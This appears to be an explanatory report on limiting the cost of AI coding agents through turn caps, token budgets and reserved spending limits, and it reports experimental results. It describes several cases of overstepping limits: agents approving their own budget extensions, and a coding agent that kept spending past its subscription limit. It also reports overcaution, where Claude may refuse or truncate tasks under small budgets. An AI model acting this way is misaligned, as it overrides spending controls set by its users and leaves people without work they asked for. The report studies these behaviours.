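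A single turn limit would not have separated failed runs from successful ones. For the plotting library Matplotlib, failed runs averaged 45 turns and successful ones 20, but for the documentation tool Sphinx the averages were 36 and 31. Repeated errors weren't a clear sign of failure either, because 36 of the 50 successful runs also hit the same error more than once.

The plugin does three things. It gives the agent short facts about the project, such as how to run its tests. It removes the descriptions of tools that the agent doesn't use, since the agent saw 23 tools at every turn and never called 16 of them. It also watches for unproductive loops, which it first tries to redirect and then stops. Li and colleagues tested each part separately in Claude Code, on 277 tasks. The savings, in percent, were:

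| Part of the plugin | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the project | 11.8 | 14.3 |
| Removing unused tools | 13.2 | 17.7 |
| Stopping unproductive loops | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| All three | 23.6 | 30.9 |

Across five combinations of agent and model, the whole plugin cut average costs by 18.4% to 30.9%, after counting the cost of running the plugin itself. The success rate rose slightly in four combinations and fell by one percentage point in the fifth.

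Failed tasks accounted for almost a third of the spending, but the part of the plugin aimed at them saved the least. Most of the savings came from making every task cheaper, whether or not it succeeded. More than half of the money spent after a repeated error went to runs that later succeeded, so stopping every run at a repeated error would have lost a lot of good work.

The plugin needs some history before it saves money. In five of the six projects it raised costs at first, although all six were cheaper by the sixth task. It used the benchmark's results, which showed whether earlier tasks had succeeded, to determine how long a successful run normally takes. A team without hidden tests would need another reliable sign of success, such as a reviewer accepting the change.

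### Cost per solved task

A cheap run that fails still costs money, so the average price of a run is a poor basis for comparing agents. Weinberger and Hozez use a measure that includes the failures:

cost per solved task = average cost of a run / share of runs that solve the task

Suppose one agent costs $1.00 per run and solves 40% of its tasks, while another costs $1.50 per run and solves 75%. The first costs $2.50 per solved task and the second $2.00, so the second is cheaper per solved task even though each run costs more.

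The same measure shows how much failures add to a budget. If the 60 runs that Li and colleagues examined had cost $100 in total, the 50 successful ones would have cost $1.36 each and the 10 failures $3.20 each. Including the failures, the cost per solved task would have been $2.00. A budget based only on the successful runs would have been about a third too low.

As with StopLoss, a lower cost per solved task can come with fewer solved tasks. When Li and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code at a low reasoning setting, the cost per run fell by 45.5% and the success rate fell from 74.7% to 65.1%, so the cost per solved task fell by about 37%. If a normal run costs $1, then 100 runs at the low setting save $45.50 and solve 9.6 fewer tasks. The low setting is therefore worth using only if a solved task is worth less than about $4.74.

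The count of solved tasks has to come from hidden tests or careful review, because each false pass in the agent's own reports lowers its apparent cost per solved task. A full comparison would also include the time people spend checking the work, which for a small repair may well cost more than the tokens.

### Falling prices and growing use

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped 13-fold a year. At the start of 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

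If that rate held for coding agents, a repair that costs $1 today would cost about 8 cents in a year. But the estimate comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Rates also differ a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the cost per correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another.

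Users get the full saving from lower prices only if they keep giving agents the same work. Many switch to stronger models as they appear, assign longer tasks or run several agents at once. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers often ran several agent sessions in parallel and that their total use was growing rapidly. By November, according to OpenAI, the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that would come to $600,000 per person. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but a customer whose staff worked the same way would have to pay close to list prices.

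## Caps on turns and tokens, and what agents do when told of them

A cap is the simplest protection against a run that costs many times more than usual. It can limit turns, time, tokens or money, and each type of cap stops different runs. Any cap will also cut off some runs that would have succeeded. How many depends on where the developer sets the cap and whether they tell the agent about it.

### What each kind of cap catches

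| Cap on | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | An agent that keeps issuing commands, whatever they are | A single command that hangs for hours, or a few turns with very long replies |
| Time | A hung command or an endless build | A fast agent, or several at once, using a lot of tokens in a few minutes |
| Tokens | Long replies and long command output | Differences in price between models, and between new, cached and output tokens |
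| Money | An expensive run, whatever the reason | A cheap run that holds up other work all day |

A turn cap is easy to enforce because the harness only has to count turns. It also limits cost fairly well, since turn count explained 84% of the variation in cost in the runs that Kumar and Pandey compared. But 60 turns can cost far more with an expensive model than with a cheap one.

A run can hit a time cap for reasons unrelated to the task. If the provider's servers are slow, a run that normally takes 50 minutes may reach a one-hour limit.

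A developer who sets a token cap has to know which tokens count toward it. In the earlier example, a run starts with 10,000 tokens of text and adds 500 at each turn. If the harness counts everything the model reads, a cap of 100,000 tokens stops the run at its ninth turn, when the total reaches 108,000. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that counts only what is new at each turn. Under that count, the same cap allows 200 turns, by which time the model has read about 12 million tokens.

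Developers can combine caps, and the run then stops at whichever it reaches first. A cap on money and a cap on time each stop most of the runaway runs that the other misses.

### Default limits and what happens at them

Many users never set a cap, so the default matters. Claude Code has no turn limit by default. According to Anthropic's *CLI reference*, the options for capping turns or dollars work only in print mode, which runs a request without an interactive session.

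OpenAI's toolkit for building agents has a default limit of 10 turns, according to Tessl's *Core agents*, a third-party copy of the documentation for version 0.6.0. That is very few for a software repair. OpenAI's *Running agents* explains that a run that exceeds the limit ends with an error.

| Harness | Limit | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | None by default; optional caps on turns and dollars in print mode | An error with no final message; the user can resume the session |
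| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 turns (version 0.6.0) | An error |
| Gemini CLI | No turn limit by default | Its loop detector may still stop the run |
| mini-SWE-agent | Caps on steps and cost | The run ends with the status "LimitsExceeded" |
| Hermes, for repeated checks | 100 checks by default | A pause |

A run can finish its work and still end in an error at the cap. In the earlier example from Anthropic, Claude fixes a failing test in four turns, counting the closing message. With a cap of three, the tests would pass, but the run would end in an error and without a message explaining what Claude had changed. A script that discards the work after any error would lose the completed fix.

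When an agent hits its turn limit, some of its work may be hard to recover. In a forum post titled *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user of OpenAI's toolkit reports that they could then get neither the agent's final output nor its last tool result. Allowing one more attempt raised the same error. An answer that exists only in the conversation may be lost, though changes the agent has saved to a file should survive.

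A cap avoids this problem if it pauses the session instead of ending it. Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic Adds Dollar Caps to Claude Agent Sessions* reports that Anthropic introduced a dollar limit of this kind in August 2026, so somebody can look at the work before deciding whether to pay for more.

Turn caps can also reset without the user noticing. If a program using Anthropic's toolkit has another message waiting when the agent reaches its turn cap, that message starts a new count from zero. The dollar total carries over between messages, so a dollar cap is safer for a program that keeps sending them.

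### Fixed turn caps

Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, tested how much a turn cap saves and how many solved tasks it loses. They ran Trae Agent with three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, first without a cap. They then set three caps for each model, based on how many turns its own uncapped runs had taken:

| Model | 25th percentile | 50th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
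| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44 turns | 52 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 28.5 | 44.5 |
| GPT 4.1 | 39 | 49.5 | 66 |

A cap at the 75th percentile is one that three-quarters of the uncapped runs would have stayed within. After every command, the harness also reminded the agent how many turns it had left. The number of tasks solved out of 100, and the total cost, were:

| Cap | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
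|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 for $585 | 63 for $408 | 62 for $322 |
| 75th percentile | 71 for $447 | 65 for $129 | 57 for $198 |
| 50th percentile | 63 for $384 | 52 for $82 | 57 for $163 |
| 25th percentile | 60 for $313 | 26 for $51 | 49 for $120 |

The loosest cap cut costs by 24% to 68%, and Gao and Peng recommend it as the best balance. Whether they are right depends on how much a solved task is worth. With Claude, the cap saved $138 but led to four fewer solved tasks, so it was worthwhile only if each of those tasks was worth less than about $35. For GPT 4.1, the break-even value was about $25 per task.

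Gemini's 68% saving probably came from stopping a few very long runs. The cap reduced its total number of turns by only 28%, but the text it read fell by 65%, because an agent rereads the most in the last turns of a long run. Under the tightest cap, Gemini produced no patch on 63 of the 100 tasks.

These savings are probably larger than a developer would get today. The researchers switched off prompt caching, so the agent reread the whole record at full price on every late turn, and cutting those turns saved more than it would with caching on. They also ran each setup only once, so a difference of two to five tasks out of 100, including Gemini's apparent improvement, could easily be chance.

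Gao and Peng argue that a deadline can keep an agent focused. On one bug in the mathematics library SymPy, Gemini with a cap found the cause and fixed it in 35 turns. Without a cap, it misread the first error message, repeatedly rewrote the same method, spent many of its turns repairing errors it had introduced, and failed after 82 turns. In ten repeats of each setup, the capped agent solved the task eight times and the uncapped agent four times. The difference is in the direction they expected, but ten runs of each are too few to rule out chance.

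### Caps the agent doesn't know about

The reminders seem to account for much of the success of these caps. To estimate what would happen without them, Gao and Peng went back to the uncapped runs and counted every success that had taken more turns than the cap as a failure:

| Cap | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile, with reminders | 71 | 65 | 57 |
| 75th percentile, without | 63 | 54 | 54 |
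| 25th percentile, with reminders | 60 | 26 | 49 |
| 25th percentile, without | 24 | 20 | 24 |

The estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that an agent stopped at the cap submits nothing. Agents often have correct code well before they finish, so a harness that submitted the code as it stood at the cap would complete some of these tasks.

Even so, Claude clearly changed its behaviour. By the same estimate, 73 of its 100 runs would have hit the tightest cap and produced no patch, but with reminders only 16 failed to produce one.

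The replay experiments by Yang, Xue and colleagues support this. They applied a fixed cap to recorded runs, in which the agents could not have known about it. The cap saved only 13% to 21% and lowered the resolve rate by 8 to 16 percentage points. In the estimate without reminders, the loosest cap lowered the rate by a similar amount, 8 to 12 points. A developer who sets a cap should therefore tell the agent about it.

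### One-time extensions

Gao and Peng also tried starting with a lower cap and raising it once. In one version, Claude began with 44 turns. If it used them all without finishing, the harness told it that it had 8 more, for a maximum of 52. In the other version, it began with 52 and could get 12 more. The researchers compared each version with a fixed cap at the same maximum:

| Model | Maximum | Solved, fixed cap | Solved, with extension | Change in cost |
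|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50th percentile | 63 | 64 | −16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50th percentile | 52 | 55 | −6% |
| GPT 4.1 | 50th percentile | 57 | 57 | −24% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75th percentile | 71 | 70 | −13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75th percentile | 65 | 64 | −24% |
| GPT 4.1 | 75th percentile | 57 | 59 | −12% |

The paper's summary gives the extra saving as 12% to 24%, which leaves out Gemini's 6%. Guo and colleagues compared their own method with a slightly different version of this one, which used only the lower pair of caps and took the percentiles from SWE-bench Lite.

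The researchers attribute the savings to fixed caps wasting turns on easy tasks, but that can't be the whole reason, because an agent that finishes after 20 turns costs the same whether its cap is 52 or 64. The two setups differ only in how many turns the agent is told it has at the start. If the savings aren't chance, the agents must have worked more economically because they were told they had fewer turns.

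One recorded run fits that explanation. On a Django task, Claude with a fixed cap of 64 turns spent more than 30 of them on a test script covering 15 classes at once, and ran out before producing a patch. When it started with 52 turns, it changed the classes one at a time, finished the edits just as those turns ran out, and used the extension to test them. But the task was hard in both setups. In ten more runs of each, Claude solved it four times with the extension and twice without.

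### How caps affect test results

A run that hits its turn cap usually counts as a failure, even if the agent needed only a few more turns. In Smékal's experiments with Kimi K3, 108 of 112 runs that had been cut off at 60 turns finished when allowed 120.

This can change a benchmark score a lot. Suppose 60 of 100 runs finish within the cap and 45 of them are correct, for a score of 45%. If the evaluator doubles the cap for the same model, and 38 of the other 40 runs then finish with half of them correct, the score rises to 64%.

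Some caps have little effect because agents usually stop before reaching them. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), models improved programs that competed against each other, with up to 30 turns to edit the code before each round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually took 23 turns, and GPT-5 and o3 about 15. The number of turns a model took had no clear connection with how often it won.

A comparison between harnesses is harder to interpret when their limits differ, as in Vats and Golev's experiment. Readers of a benchmark need to know the cap and how many runs reached it.

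Raising a cap helps only if the agent uses the extra room. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. They let Gemini 2.5 Pro use each of its two tools, one for searching and one for opening pages, up to 10, 30 or 100 times per question:

| Limit per tool | Correct answers | Searches per question | Cost per question |
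|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |

With a limit of 100, the agent stopped after about 14 searches on average because it concluded that it either had a good enough answer or was stuck. It would probably have scored about the same with a limit of 1,000. Extra time alone also did little to improve o1's results in *PaperBench*.

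### Agents that ignored their budget

If agents don't use all the turns or tokens they are allowed, telling them how many are left might help them use the remainder better. Ramp tried this and found no effect, as described in its *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*. Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so it has an interest in concluding that agents can't limit their own spending.

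Researchers gave GPT-5.4, running in mini-SWE-agent, 50,000 tokens for each SWE-bench Verified task. The prompt showed how many tokens the agent had used and how many remained, with a warning that the task would fail if the agent exceeded the budget. In more than 14,000 messages, from models of several families, the agents never mentioned the budget. Their success rates, spending and number of turns barely changed.

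Two stronger measures did no better. The researchers told the agent that its score would fall as it used more tokens, and saw no difference. They then gave it a tool for requesting more budget. The agent never used the tool in over 5,000 turns, although running out of budget meant failing the task.

Ramp suggests that models ignore such counters because nothing in their training rewards them for saving tokens. This is plausible, but Ramp doesn't test it in the article. The article also gives no figures for success rates or spending, so readers can't tell how small the changes were.

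### Agents that used their budget

Liu and colleagues got a different result with their web-search agents. After every tool result, they added a short note with the number of uses left for each tool and an instruction to make the best use of them. They also gave the agent advice at the start on how to search with a large, medium or small budget. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. Some of those gains are within the normal variation between runs, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in all nine combinations.

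The tracker did not make the agents spend less. With a limit of 10, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8% and its cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents, and the agent opened nearly twice as many pages. But the agent was then as accurate as it was with a limit of 100 and no tracker, at about two-thirds of the cost.

The researchers then built a larger system, BATS, that adjusts its approach to the remaining budget. When the agent proposes an answer, BATS checks it against each condition in the question. Depending on how much budget is left, it then accepts the answer, continues with the same approach or tries another. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 100 uses per tool, BATS answered 24.6% of the questions on one benchmark correctly, compared with 12.6% for the basic agent. It scored only 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed its check, which means that much of the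 gain came from using the rest of the budget for further attempts.

Ramp cites this paper as evidence that budgets work only when an outside system does the tracking and planning. The simple tracker is only text, though, and it helped by itself. Several other differences could explain why Ramp's counter failed:

- Liu and colleagues told the agent how to use its budget, while Ramp's counter showed only the amounts and the penalty for going over.
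- A model can plan around "six searches left" more easily than around 38,569 tokens, because it doesn't know in advance how many tokens a step will use. Turn reminders have the same advantage.
- A searcher with spare budget can simply look at more pages. A coding agent that is short of tokens has to decide what to leave out, which is harder.

Counting in small units may help for another reason. In *AgentGA* (2026), 16 agents were each allowed 180 experiments to improve their score in a competition. Fourteen stopped before using 90% of them, after a median of 22.5 experiments. All 14 had mentioned the allowance when planning, and 13 noted in their final review that they hadn't used it all. They had stopped mostly because they thought further results would be no better or only noise. Yet 11 of the 14 had achieved their best score in the last fifth of the experiments they ran, which suggests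 that they were still improving.

When the harness instead prompted each agent to run three experiments and then started a new agent, 98.2% of the agents ran at least three. The whole series ran a median of about 240 experiments. Agents may therefore be more likely to use all of a small allowance than all of a large one.

### Models built to follow a budget

Developers can also train models to use fewer tokens. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) describes a training method that reduces a coding agent's reward for some of its turns. Penalising a larger share of turns generally reduced token use further, but the agent also solved fewer tasks. The method worked best when it penalised the turns in which the model was most certain of what to write next, perhaps because those turns contained the smallest amount of useful thinking.

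Anthropic now lets developers set a total token budget for its models, of at least 20,000 tokens, and the model receives a running countdown. Anthropic says Claude uses the countdown to decide what to do first and to finish with a summary instead of stopping partway through. Most of its recent models support this, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, but Claude Code doesn't.

The documentation contains no measurements, so it isn't independent evidence that the models keep to their budgets. Anthropic calls the budget a hint, which Claude may exceed to finish an action that would be worse to interrupt.

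The harness still has to cap the whole run, even when a developer combines the feature with the hard limit that Anthropic recommends. That limit applies to the output of a single request, and a run can consist of hundreds of requests.

### Budgets that make agents stop too soon

An agent that pays attention to its budget can also overreact. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* warned that if a budget was clearly too small for the task, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, Claude might refuse the task, cut it down drastically or stop early with part of the work done. The November version omits this warning, though it covers many of the same models.

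The model responds to the budget figure it receives, even if that figure is wrong. Anthropic gives the example of a developer who resends the full record with each request and also subtracts the tokens already used from the budget. The countdown then falls too fast, so Claude hurries to finish although it has plenty of tokens left.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's collapse at 19 turns may be partly a reaction of this kind, but the model could equally have run out of turns while still doing useful work. Reminders helped Gemini much less than they helped the other two models. With them, 63 of its runs ended without a patch, compared with an estimated 73 without them.

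### Who approves more spending

Ramp first let the coding agent decide whether a run that had reached its limit could continue. The agent approved its own extension 97% of the time when the prompt made continuing the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented both choices neutrally. Since only the wording changed, the difference suggests that the agent wasn't basing its decision only on the state of the work.

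The researchers then gave the decision to a separate model, which saw the task, the tokens used and a list of the files changed, tests run and commands issued. They tested six models on 100 runs that had reached the limit, half of which would go on to succeed. The approver scored one point for approving a run that succeeded, nothing for approving one that failed, and half a point for refusing. The share of correct decisions, in percent, was:

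| Approver | No advice | Good advice | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56 | 98 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49 | 84 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 100 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 98 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 | 64 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67 | 90 | 34 |

Without advice, only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did clearly better than guessing. When given a short recommendation from "a colleague", most of the models followed it whether it was right or wrong. Warning them that it might be wrong helped only slightly. The coding agent's own account of its progress could similarly mislead an approver that reads it.

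When the researchers told the models each run's actual chance of success, all six did the arithmetic correctly and made the right decision every time, but they couldn't estimate that chance from the record.

Ramp's article contradicts itself on how often the models approved requests. The text says that four of the six approved almost every request, but the article's accuracy figures imply approval rates of only 53% to 59% for all six. A model that approved almost every request would be right about nearly all the runs that succeed and wrong about nearly all those that fail. According to the accuracy figures, GPT-5.4 approved 58% of the runs that succeed and 60% of those that fail.

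### When an extension is worth the money

An extension is worth buying if:

added chance of success × value of a solved task > cost of the extension

Suppose a solved task is worth $20 and 20 more turns cost $1.50. The extra turns pay for themselves if they raise the chance of success by more than 7.5 percentage points ($1.50 / $20).

The extension's value depends on how much it raises the chance of correct code, because the code may already be correct. If that chance is 30% now and would be 40% after 20 more turns, the extension is worth $2.00 and the agent should continue. If the chance would rise only to 35%, the extension is worth $1.00 and the agent should stop. Money already spent doesn't affect the decision, because stopping doesn't recover it.

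By this measure, Ramp's scoring was very strict. It gave half a point for refusing an extension, so approving one made sense only if it had at least a 50% chance of success, as if the extension cost $10 on a $20 task. An agent that approves 97% of its own extensions may be right to do so if nearly all of them have more than a 7.5% chance of working.

Later extensions are harder to justify. The record is longer by then, so the next 20 turns might cost $1.80 and need to add 9 points to be worthwhile. The chance of success also usually falls, as it does with repeated repairs.

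An extension can also produce wrong code that looks right. Suppose it adds a 10% chance of a correct fix and a 10% chance of a false pass that costs $10 to find and repair. The expected gain from the fix is $2.00 and the expected loss from the false pass is $1.00, so the extension is worth $1.00, which is less than its price.

A team can estimate the added chance of solving a task with more turns by letting a sample of its capped runs continue and checking the code before and after. Gao and Peng's results give a rough idea of what to expect. Raising Claude's cap from 52 to 64 turns cost $63 more and solved eight more tasks, or about $8 each. Removing the cap cost another $138 and solved four more, or about $35 each. If a solved task is worth $20, only the first change is worth the money.

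## How a spending limit is enforced, and how it fails

A dollar limit is harder to enforce than a turn limit. The harness can count a turn before it begins, but nobody knows exactly what a model call will cost until it ends, because the price depends on how much the model writes. The limit may therefore stop an agent only after it has overspent. When several agents share a budget, each can appear to stay within the limit while together they exceed it.

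### Alerts, checks after a call and reservations

An alert sends someone a message when spending reaches a set amount, but the agent keeps running. The alert protects the budget only if that person reads the message and acts in time.

A harness that checks the limit after each call adds up the cost of the finished calls and blocks any further call once the total reaches the limit. The call that crosses the limit has already finished by then, so the run can overspend by up to the cost of that call.

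With a limit that reserves money, the harness sets aside the most the next call could cost before sending it. If there isn't enough left, the harness blocks the call.

Suppose a run has a limit of $10.00 and has spent $9.80, and the next call will cost $0.50:

| Control | What happens | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| Alert at $10.00 | The call goes ahead, somebody gets a message and the run continues | $10.30 and rising |
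| Check after each call | The call goes ahead, then the harness stops the run | $10.30 |
| Reservation | The harness refuses the call | $9.80 |

When the spending limit is checked after each call, long runs tend to exceed it by more, because the model has the longest record to read in the last calls.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested five existing controls on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a limit of 2 cents. All five let the agent exceed the limit in all 30 runs. Three capped steps or turns, which limits spending only indirectly. The other two tracked spending in dollars but checked it after each call. Khan's own program, which reserves money before each call, never exceeded the limit.

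The 30 runs were nearly identical because Khan had set the temperature to zero, so together they provide little more evidence than a single run. Another 160 runs at a range of temperatures are better evidence, and the program stayed within the limit in all of them.

### The reservation procedure

A harness that reserves money goes through four steps for every call:

1. **Estimate the worst case.** Multiply the number of tokens in the context by the input price. Add the longest reply the harness will allow, multiplied by the output price.
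2. **Reserve that amount or refuse the call.** Compare the worst case with the balance and subtract it in one indivisible operation, so that no other agent can use the balance in between.
3. **Make the call**, with the same limit on the length of the reply.
4. **Return the unused part** once the provider reports what the call used.

As pseudocode:

```
worst_case = input_tokens * input_price + max_reply * output_price

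with lock:                        # one agent at a time
    if worst_case > balance:
        stop                      # refuse the call
    balance = balance - worst_case

reply = model(context, max_reply)

with lock:
    balance = balance + (worst_case - reply.cost)
```

Suppose the context holds 20,000 tokens, the harness allows a reply of up to 4,000, and the prices are $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The call can cost at most $0.06 for input and $0.06 for output, so the harness reserves $0.12. If the model writes only 800 tokens, the call costs $0.072 and the harness returns $0.048 to the balance.

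Prompt caching widens the gap between the reservation and the real price. The provider may no longer have the text in its cache, so the harness has to reserve the full input price. If the whole context came from the cache at a tenth of that price, the same call would cost $0.018, less than a sixth of the reservation.

A call can also fail halfway, leaving it unclear whether the provider will charge for it. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents that handles this case. The system releases the reservation if the call certainly never started, and charges the maximum if the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement.

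A spending control can try to reduce costs before it refuses a call. TokenOps, an open-source cost control from Microsoft, switches to a cheaper model when a run has used about 80% of its budget and tells the agent to answer from what it already has. Switching models loses the cache, which can offset part of the savings when a run is long. If the most the next call could cost exceeds the remaining budget, TokenOps can shorten the permitted reply, and it stops the run only as a last resort.

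In 27 trials, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents with no control to 1.4 cents, and raised the number of runs that finished under the cap from 18 to 26. Counting runs that finish under the cap favours a system designed to enforce one, and Microsoft acknowledges that TokenOps can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### How two agents can spend the same money

Reserving in one indivisible operation matters most when agents work at the same time. Suppose two agents share a budget with $1.00 left, and each checks the balance before making a call that costs $0.90:

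| Step | What happens | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A reads the balance and finds $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 2 | Agent B reads the balance and finds $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 3 | Agent A's call costs $0.90 | $0.10 |
| 4 | Agent B's call costs $0.90 | −$0.80 |

The agents spend $1.80 and exceed the limit by $0.80, although both checks were correct at the time. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order of events. If B had read the balance after step 3, it would have found $0.10 and stopped. A model call can take many seconds, which gives another agent time to read an outdated balance.

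With a reservation, the harness deducts A's $0.90 from the balance before A makes the call. That leaves $0.10, so the harness refuses B's call, however close together the two requests are. A check that doesn't reserve money can't prevent the race, even if it calculates the worst case correctly.

Another solution is to divide the budget in advance. If each agent gets $0.50, neither can spend the other's share. But neither can make a $0.90 call, even though the whole budget would cover it.

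In *Concordat* (2026), a toolkit for building agents, an agent that delegates work to another also gives it part of its own budget. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $10 that gave another agent −$5 would have ended up with $15. That version also did not enforce a dollar budget that had run out. The next version fixed both mistakes.

Microsoft made a simpler mistake in an early version of TokenOps. A research agent and a summarising agent ran as separate programs, and each kept its own count of its spending. Each started from zero with the run's full $2 budget, so together they could have spent $4 while passing every check. The developers fixed this by moving the count into one record that both agents share.

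By default, TokenOps still reads a local copy of that record and updates the shared one just after each call, which is faster. Agents working at the same time could therefore act on an outdated total. A stricter setting reads the shared record before every call.

### Khan's test of concurrent agents

Khan reproduced the race with three agents that each made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. The amounts were tiny, so the table gives them in thousandths of a cent. A call cost 23 of these units, and the harness estimated its worst case at 31:

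| Design | Limit | Runs over the limit | Average spending | Calls allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 69 | 3 of 3 |
| Shared balance with a lock, in Python | 60 | 0 of 30 | 23 | 1 of 3 |
| Shared balance with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Separate allowances, in Rust | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Separate allowances, in Rust | 100 | 0 of 30 | 69 | 3 of 3 |

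The locked version in Rust spent so little because Khan gave it a much shorter prompt.

The locked designs stayed under the limit of 60 units but allowed only one call. Two calls would have cost 46 units, but each had to reserve 31, and two reservations came to 62. When Khan divided the 60 units into three allowances of 20, no agent could reserve the 31 it needed, so none of them did any work.

These runs were also at temperature zero, so the 30 repeats show that the race can happen but don't measure how often it happens in practice. Whether the race causes overspending also depends on the size of the limit. Three calls cost 69 units, so the unguarded agents would have stayed within a limit of 69 or more by luck.

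For a single agent, a four-line Python counter that used the same estimates never exceeded the limit either. The advantage of Khan's version is that the Rust compiler rejects a program that copies a budget or uses one after handing it to another agent, so a developer can't create the race by forgetting a lock. Most of the agent frameworks Khan examined are in Python, which has no such check.

### What the estimate misses

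If the estimate behind a reservation is too high, the harness refuses calls that would have fit within the spending limit. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times.

In a test with Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, the harness had a spending limit of 5 cents. It let 22 of 40 tasks run and refused the other 18, with almost a full cent unspent. At the average price so far, that money would have paid for about five more tasks. But the reservations were 5.64 times the actual cost, so a typical one came to slightly more than a cent, which was more than was left. Counting the tokens with the provider's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, brought estimates to within about 10% of the real cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to every call.

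An estimate that is too low is worse, because the run can exceed its limit. Reasoning models often cause low estimates because providers charge for the thinking these models do before they answer, which can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible reply. According to Khan, the usual limit on reply length doesn't cover this thinking, so the developer should also limit the thinking through the provider's settings. Allowing 1,024 thinking tokens at $15 per million would add about 1.5 cents to each reservation.

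The harness can also return too much money to the budget after a call. Many programs receive a reply in pieces as the model writes it, with the token count at the end. If somebody cancels the reply partway through, that count may never arrive, although the provider still charges for the text it produced. The cautious rule in *Agent libOS* would help because it keeps the full reservation when the cost is unclear.

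Even a completed call can come with a wrong count, and Khan cites four reports of missing or incorrect usage figures. To see how much this matters, Khan simulated a provider that reported only part of what it charged for:

| Share of the charge reported | Sessions over the limit | Average overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 of 1,000 | 0% |
| Half | 666 of 1,000 | 14% |
| A fifth | 1,000 of 1,000 | 138% |

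Comparing the count with the provider's actual bill every three calls reduced the average overshoot in the worst of these cases from 138% to 23%. This requires up-to-date billing data, which providers don't always offer.

A price change during a run would also make the estimate wrong. Some harnesses have no price data at all. *Concordat* counts tokens itself but relies on the developer's program to report each charge in dollars. Without those reports, it can't enforce the dollar limit.

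A harness that counts only model calls doesn't record the agent's other spending. An agent may rent a server, pay for web searches or run a program that uses another company's model. Each of these services needs its own spending limit, unless the agent has no access to an account that can pay for it.

### Which provider limits stop spending

A provider's limit covers every call it bills to an account or project, including calls the harness didn't record. But some of these limits only send a warning, and those that do stop spending can take a while to act:

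| Control | What it covers | At the limit | Delay or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Monthly spending | Sends a notification | Doesn't stop anything |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | An organisation, project or API key, per month | Requests return an error | Spending can go slightly over |
| Gemini API spend cap | A project, per month | Requests return an error | About 10 minutes |
| Google Cloud spend cap | One service in one project, per month | Blocks further paid use of that service | Minutes, for AI services |
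| Claude Code dollar cap | One run | The run ends with an error | Works only in print mode |

OpenAI's *Spend limits* says that an alert stays active alongside a hard limit, so a team can get a warning before its requests start to fail. Reaching a hard limit returns a 429 error, as does sending requests too quickly. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* lists separate codes for the two cases, because waiting and retrying works only when requests were sent too quickly. A harness that retries after every 429 error could keep trying until the limit resets at the end of the month.

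The effect of OpenAI's spending limits has changed several times. According to Willison (2024), the page for setting a project's limit said OpenAI would reject further requests once the project exceeded it. The forum post *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* quotes different wording, which calls the budget a soft threshold and says requests will continue. In another thread, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, users reported that limits that used to stop their requests had disappeared. Hard limits returned on 22 July 2026, according to the software vendor Torii.

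A user reports in *My codex session hit its subscription limit* that, three days before that date, a coding agent reached its subscription limit and kept spending through a paid account. The user says the July bill came to $812 despite a $600 limit.

A team can find out what a spending limit currently does by setting it to a dollar or two on a spare project and deliberately exceeding it.

Google's project spending caps take about 10 minutes to act, and customers pay for anything they use in the meantime, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports that one developer's charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes, even after they deleted all their keys. At that rate, a 10-minute delay would cost $100.

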